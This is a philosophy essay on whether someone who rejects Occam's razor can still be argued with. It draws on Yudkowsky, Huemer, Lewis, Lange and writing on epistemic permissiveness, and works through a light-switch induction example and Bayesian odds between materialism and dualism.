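People can argue productively without sharing every principle or all their evidence. Someone who distrusts one encyclopedia, for example, can consult another. But someone who never infers B from A and "if A, then B" can't follow an argument at all. Defenders of the common-ground charge think the razor is more like that rule of inference than like an encyclopedia.

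### Two versions of the charge

In *A Priori*, Yudkowsky suggests that we can't argue anything to a rock because a rock lacks the inner workings that would let an argument change it. He thinks the same may be true of someone who hasn't accepted the razor. His argument is roughly this:

1. An argument can change a mind only if that mind already follows certain rules for getting from some claims to others.
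2. Preferring simpler hypotheses may be one of those rules.

Therefore, it may be impossible to argue with someone who doesn't prefer simpler hypotheses.

The other version comes from an online exchange about ethics. One participant had argued that no moral code is correct. Whatever anyone offers as the standard of right and wrong, somebody can always deny that it matters, because there is no agreed standard for choosing standards. Another participant replied that people who argue this way could just as well deny the razor, the evidence of their own eyes, or that 2 + 2 = 4, and asked why the two of them were debating at all. We can set out the reply like this:

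1. If the fact that someone can always deny a moral claim is reason enough to reject it, the same fact is reason enough to reject any claim, including the razor.
2. People who may reject any claim for this reason have no reason to accept each other's arguments.
3. A debate has a point only if the people in it could have reason to accept each other's arguments.

Therefore, if the fact that someone can always deny a claim is reason enough to reject it, debate has no point.

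This argument is against a bad reason for rejecting things, so it doesn't affect someone who rejects the razor for a better reason, such as a specific objection to how philosophers use it. The participant who made the argument also said that a productive conversation requires people to be open to finding a new idea persuasive because of the intuitions it prompts and how coherent it is, but did not include the razor among the requirements.

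The first participant granted that, in principle, we can't know anything. But they said they had to act as if their reasoning and senses worked and the world were fairly lawful, and that other people seem to do the same. Hardly anyone disagrees about what will happen if we drop a rock. When people do disagree about such things, they can usually reach agreement or at least find out why they don't. People's ethical intuitions differ much more, and so do their views about what to do when those intuitions conflict.

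This answer is good but incomplete. It is good because a debate about rocks depends on what people actually accept, not on what they could deny. But people who expect the next rock to fall already prefer "rocks fall" to "rocks fall until tomorrow", so in agreeing about rocks they may already share the razor, or something close to it.

### A light switch and two million patterns

That suggests a better argument for the charge. Suppose a switch has turned on a light on each of the last 20 days, and we want to know whether it will do so tomorrow. The light can be on or off each day, so there are 2²¹, or 2,097,152, possible patterns over the 21 days. Only two of them fit what we have seen, one with the light on tomorrow and one with it off. If all the patterns started out equally probable, these two are still equally probable, so the chance that the light comes on tomorrow is 1/2, as it would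 be even after 20,000 days.

This gives us the following argument:

1. Whatever we have observed, some hypotheses that fit it perfectly make opposite predictions about what we haven't observed.
2. Someone who treats every possible pattern as equally probable will never find that observations favor one of these predictions over another.
3. Most of the things people argue about, such as whether a medicine will work, go beyond what anyone has observed.

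Therefore, we can't use evidence to argue with such a person about most things.

I see no way around this argument, but it doesn't establish the whole charge. It shows that some hypotheses must start out more probable than others, but not that these must be the simpler ones. Suppose Omar gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the light will stop working tomorrow, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it will always work. We can't talk him out of this today, since both hypotheses fit everything we have seen. But if the light comes on tomorrow, he will have to give up the first hypothesis and agree with us. So we can still argue with Omar, but we have to wait a day for the evidence. If he instead kept predicting that the light would fail the next day, we might never agree about what would happen next, but we could still point out how often his predictions had failed.

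The conclusion also applies only to arguments from evidence. Someone who thinks every pattern equally probable can still follow a proof, check a sum, and notice that two of their beliefs contradict each other, none of which a rock can do. Yudkowsky's comparison with a rock therefore goes too far if the person lacks only the razor.

### What exactly does the critic reject?

The charge is strongest against someone who rejects every preference for simplicity, including a preference for "the light always comes on" over its two million rivals. Probably no one lives this way. Huemer lists the philosopher Steven Hales as disputing the razor in general, but a person can do that and still expect the light to come on because of what they know about wiring. A defender of the charge will reply that this knowledge came from people who preferred "copper conducts electricity" to "copper conducts electricity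 until tomorrow". The defender is right that the critic relies on some preference of this kind, but we can discuss the wiring without the critic first admitting it.

Other critics accept the razor in science and reject it elsewhere. McIntyre distinguishes "ideal" parsimony from "non-ideal" parsimony, which protects scientists from fitting their theories to noise, and thinks the non-ideal kind has strong inductive support in science. Someone with this view will agree with us about lights, medicines and planets, and will reject only arguments that use simplicity to choose between philosophical theories.

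One might object that this position is unstable, because philosophers also appeal to parsimony against solipsism, the view that nothing exists outside one's own mind. If we need the razor to reject solipsism, then a critic who gives it up in philosophy might also lose the grounds for believing in the lights and planets. The critic could answer that we know there are planets in some other way. But they don't have to settle this to have a debate, because their opponents aren't solipsists either, and two people can rely on a belief they share even if neither could defend it against everyone.

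Some philosophers reject only part of the razor. Lewis wanted theories to posit few kinds of thing and use few basic notions, but he did not care how many things of each kind they posited. Huemer agrees with Nolan that number matters too, but he doubts that parsimony about what exists is evidence in typical philosophical disputes. Lewis and Huemer therefore each reject something the other accepts. If rejecting part of the razor made it impossible to argue with someone, neither could have argued with the other, or with most philosophers.

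People who accept the razor can also disagree about how to apply it. One reader of *A Priori* notes that Yudkowsky elsewhere calls many-worlds the most parsimonious interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. It needs few laws but a great many branches, so the reader asks how we should measure parsimony. Baron and Tallant say that the razor only lets us call one theory preferable to another in a certain respect. To decide which is preferable overall, we would have to score both on every theoretical virtue. We can still argue about the rest of this comparison with a critic who rejects one form of simplicity.

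Finally, some critics deny that simpler theories are more likely to be true. In arguing for this, Roche assumes, as most of his opponents do, that it is rational to believe one theory and disbelieve another only if the first is more probable. According to Lange, Carnap judged a proposed definition of a concept by how well it matches past usage, how clear and consistent it is, how fruitful it is, and how simple it is. He thought simplicity was the least important of these, and that it made a definition better but was not a sign that the definition was true. A person could still argue with Carnap about any of these criteria.

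This last kind of rejection may still have wider consequences than it seems to. Roche thinks his argument is also a problem for inference to the best explanation as usually understood. If we often infer that a theory is true because it is the best explanation, and simplicity is part of what makes an explanation best, then denying that simplicity raises a theory's probability puts many ordinary inferences in doubt. But Roche's target is a general thesis, and someone who rejects it can still infer that there was one burglar if police records or footprints make one burglar more probable than two.

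### A critic who argues back

Huemer is a useful test of the charge because he rejects the razor in the disputes where philosophers most rely on it, and argues about it in detail with people who accept it. He agrees with them that the razor works in science and detective work, and he uses those cases to find out why, stating the possible reasons with Bayes' theorem. He also takes his opponents to be claiming that simpler theories are more likely to be true, so the two sides are at least discussing the same claim.

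Because of this, objections can make a difference to Huemer's view. When a referee for the journal questioned his comparison of families of curves, he granted part of the objection and answered the rest. Later critics, including Lange, argued that reasons Huemer takes seriously for using the razor in science carry over to philosophy, so they didn't need him to accept the razor in philosophy first.

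Huemer may be using the razor against itself. He concludes that parsimony typically has no evidential value in philosophy because the four known reasons for valuing it fail. In doing so, he seems to deny that there is a further reason because we have no need to posit one. But he can defend the more cautious conclusion that nobody has yet given us a reason to count parsimony in philosophical disputes. That conclusion requires only the razor of silence, which anyone can accept.

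A defender of the charge may say, probably rightly, that the debate works only because Huemer accepts the razor in science. If he had denied that scientists ever have reason to prefer simpler theories, his opponents couldn't have asked him to extend those reasons to philosophy. They would have had to start further back, with the light switch example. But then the common ground is the razor's use in science, or the reasons behind that use, and materialists can't bring the charge against someone who accepts these and rejects Smart's argument for the brain-process theory. Huemer notes that Smart himself later thought better of his appeal to simplicity.

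### Arguing without the razor

Suppose a materialist and a dualist agree not to use the razor. They can still look for inconsistencies. An exchange among readers of *A Priori* shows how this works. One reader suggested that someone could be in exactly the same physical state as you and have completely different experiences. Another replied that we talk about our experiences, so our experiences must affect the physical world. The disagreement involves three claims:

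- Our experiences cause us to talk about them.
- Physical events have only physical causes.
- Our experiences are not physical.

These can't all be true, so everyone has to give up at least one. An interactionist gives up the second, an epiphenomenalist the first and a materialist the third. Consistency doesn't determine which one to give up. The reader who replied defended the second claim by saying that it isn't known but is "the most parsimonious hypothesis", so the reader was relying on the razor again. Without the razor, the reader would have to point to what neuroscientists have found.

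Arguments from an opponent's own premises work in much the same way. Critics of Lewis can point out that he accepted qualitative parsimony and that his worlds contain every possible kind of thing. Lewis then has to explain why kinds in other worlds don't count, or accept that his theory is unparsimonious by his own standard. Such an argument can change the mind of someone who hadn't noticed the problem, but a philosopher can usually find a premise to revise.

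Differences in likelihood can lead both sides to the same conclusion. Suppose the materialist thinks simplicity makes materialism ten times as probable as interactionism, while the dualist thinks the two start out equally probable. If neuroscientists then find something that is five times as probable if materialism is true as if interactionism is true, the odds in favor of materialism become 50 to 1 for the materialist and 5 to 1 for the dualist. They still disagree about how much simplicity counts, but both now think interactionism is probably false. If the rival view is instead epiphenomenalism, which makes the same predictions as materialism, the finding leaves the materialist's odds at 10 to 1 and the dualist's at even.

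Intuitions about cases like the stopped clock were enough, without the razor, to turn most philosophers against defining knowledge as justified true belief. Choosing a replacement without the razor is harder. Lange observes that philosophers generally look for a single extra condition to cover all such cases, and avoid adding a separate condition for each. Someone with no preference for unified theories could define knowledge as justified true belief except in the stopped clock case and every other known counterexample. This definition agrees with all our verdicts so far. It doesn't explain why the exceptions are exceptions, but someone with no preference for unified theories might not count that as a flaw.

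So these methods sometimes settle a dispute and sometimes only show the two sides what they disagree about. They settle it when one theory turns out to be inconsistent or to make worse predictions. If two theories are tied on everything except simplicity, then by definition no other kind of argument can break the tie. The two sides then learn that they disagree about how much simplicity counts, which many disputants never find out.

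Finding this out can take a while. Another reader of *A Priori* reports debating a Christian who held that reasoning itself presupposes Christian beliefs. It took 25 emails to learn that the man also rejected evolution and an old Earth, and the reader resolved never to make that mistake again. Another commenter replied that people seldom admit defeat during a debate, but their opinions have often changed when you talk to them days or weeks later. If so, we can't tell whether an argument has failed from how the conversation ended.

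### Same evidence, different weights

Suppose the evidence, apart from simplicity, makes dualism four times as probable as materialism. Nadia thinks simplicity multiplies the odds of materialism by ten, which gives her odds of 10 to 4 for materialism, a probability of about 0.71. Tom thinks simplicity only doubles the odds, which gives him 2 to 4, a probability of about 0.33, so he believes dualism. Can both be rational, given that they have the same evidence and neither has made a mistake in arithmetic?

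Walker (2022), in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, explains the two main answers. According to uniqueness, a body of evidence supports at most one rational response, so Nadia or Tom, or both, must be making a mistake. Permissivists deny uniqueness. Extreme permissivists think two people with the same evidence can be fully rational in believing opposite claims, as Nadia and Tom do. Moderate permissivists think only that one person can rationally believe a claim while another rationally suspends judgment.

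Walker describes an argument for permissivism that starts from the idea that people have different epistemic standards, which we can think of as different prior probabilities. Suppose two people's standards are both very reliable and give the same answer 98 percent of the time. When the answers differ, each standard is right half the time. It seems rational for each person to keep using their own.

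The numbers support this only up to a point. Suppose Nadia and Tom consider 1,000 questions. They agree on 980 and are right about all of them. They disagree on the other 20, and each is right about 10 of those. Each is then right about 990 of the 1,000, so before they compare answers, each can be 99 percent confident. But once they learn that they disagree about a question, each has only a 1/2 chance of being right about it. A permissivist could still say that both were rational until they met.

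The argument also assumes that both standards are highly reliable. We can check how often weather forecasters are right, but nobody has checked how often materialists or dualists are right about the mind. So we have no reason to assume that Nadia's or Tom's weighting of simplicity has the 99 percent reliability that makes the example convincing.

Walker has two further objections to using permissivism to excuse philosophical disagreement. Philosophical disputes often have three or more sides, and people in them disagree about which view is true as well as about who has reasoned correctly. There are at least four theories of how mind and matter are related. If the four groups of philosophers are equally likely to be right, each has at most a 1/4 chance of being right. Even if all of them have reasoned faultlessly, each should think that their own theory is probably false.

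Permissivism about simplicity seems most plausible if it allows only a limited range of weights. Perhaps nobody can say whether simplicity should count for a factor of 2 or 10, and either is reasonable, while a factor of a billion is not. People's weightings can still be criticized. Lange doesn't insist on his own estimates of how much simplicity counts in different philosophical disputes, but he does insist that your estimate in each case match your view of the factors that make simplicity count, such as how surprising a coincidence would be if there were two separate sources. So Nadia can ask Tom why he gives simplicity a large weight against universals and a small one against dualism. If he can't find a relevant difference, he has a reason to change one of the weights.

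### Do we have to persuade the skeptic?

Nadia may never persuade Tom, and neither of them will persuade a radical skeptic. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that when we decide whether to keep a belief, we ask whether the skeptic has persuaded us, not whether we can persuade the skeptic. The essay rejects the tempting norm that we shouldn't hold any conclusion we can't prove to the satisfaction of the people we are talking to. Under that norm we would have to give up almost all our beliefs, because someone who doubts that the past is any guide to the future will never run out of ways to doubt it.

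This seems right. Yudkowsky remarks in the comments on *A Priori* that he could always build a tape recorder that plays "Two and two make five!" forever. No argument would stop it, but that is no evidence about arithmetic. Likewise, a skeptic who refuses to accept the razor and gives no reason has given us no evidence against it.

But the norm also protects critics of the razor. If Smart could keep his argument without persuading Huemer, Huemer can keep his objection without persuading every materialist. A critic who gives reasons also differs from a tape recorder, because we can examine the reasons and may find them good.

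A further problem arises if the critic seems as intelligent and well informed as we are. Kotilainen (2021), in *Begging the Question Against a Peer?*, discusses the proposal that we should then judge the critic's reliability without relying on the reasoning behind our own view. On this proposal, a materialist can't dismiss Huemer as unreliable for rejecting the razor, since the razor is what they disagree about.

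Some philosophers answer that we can have good evidence that we are unable to share. You are probably sure of the name of one of your old teachers, but you would find it hard to say what your evidence is. Kotilainen attributes this idea to Ernest Sosa, who thinks such evidence can justify a belief even though it is useless in a debate. A defender of the razor might say the same about their sense of which theories are too complicated. This is believable for an experienced physicist, who has seen many complicated theories fail. A metaphysician has had no such training, because nobody finds out which theories of universals have failed. Someone with the opposite sense of which theories are too complicated could also appeal to evidence they are unable to share.

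If justification is something we must be able to offer other people, evidence they can't see won't help, and repeating an argument to a critic who has already rejected it begs the question. But Kotilainen thinks many of the most interesting disputes don't reach this impasse, because the two sides can share a great deal of evidence, which may be enough to settle the matter. For the razor, this shared evidence would include the history of science, the mathematics of probability and the details of particular examples, which are mostly what Huemer and his critics discuss.

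A critic of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum explains why rejecting the skeptic's veto isn't enough. The essay's author, Richard, thinks it is obvious that starting a nuclear war would be bad for the world in the long run. The critic imagines an "Anti-Richard" who finds it just as obvious that it would be good, and asks why we should trust one over the other. Richard replies that there is no neutral procedure for answering such questions, so we have to judge which claims are more credible. Appealing to principles of simplicity also takes judgment, because philosophers dispute those too.

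The critic answers that we sometimes do have a reason to trust one side. Nearly everyone believes that jumping off a cliff will probably kill you, and a good explanation of why so few people disagree is that their corpses are "stacked at the bottom of the cliff". Our ancestors couldn't have learned about the effects of nuclear war on the distant future this way.

For anyone who accepts evolution, the same kind of explanation supports our preference for simple regularities in everyday life. It doesn't support a preference for fewer kinds of thing in metaphysics, since believing in universals doesn't make anyone less likely to survive.
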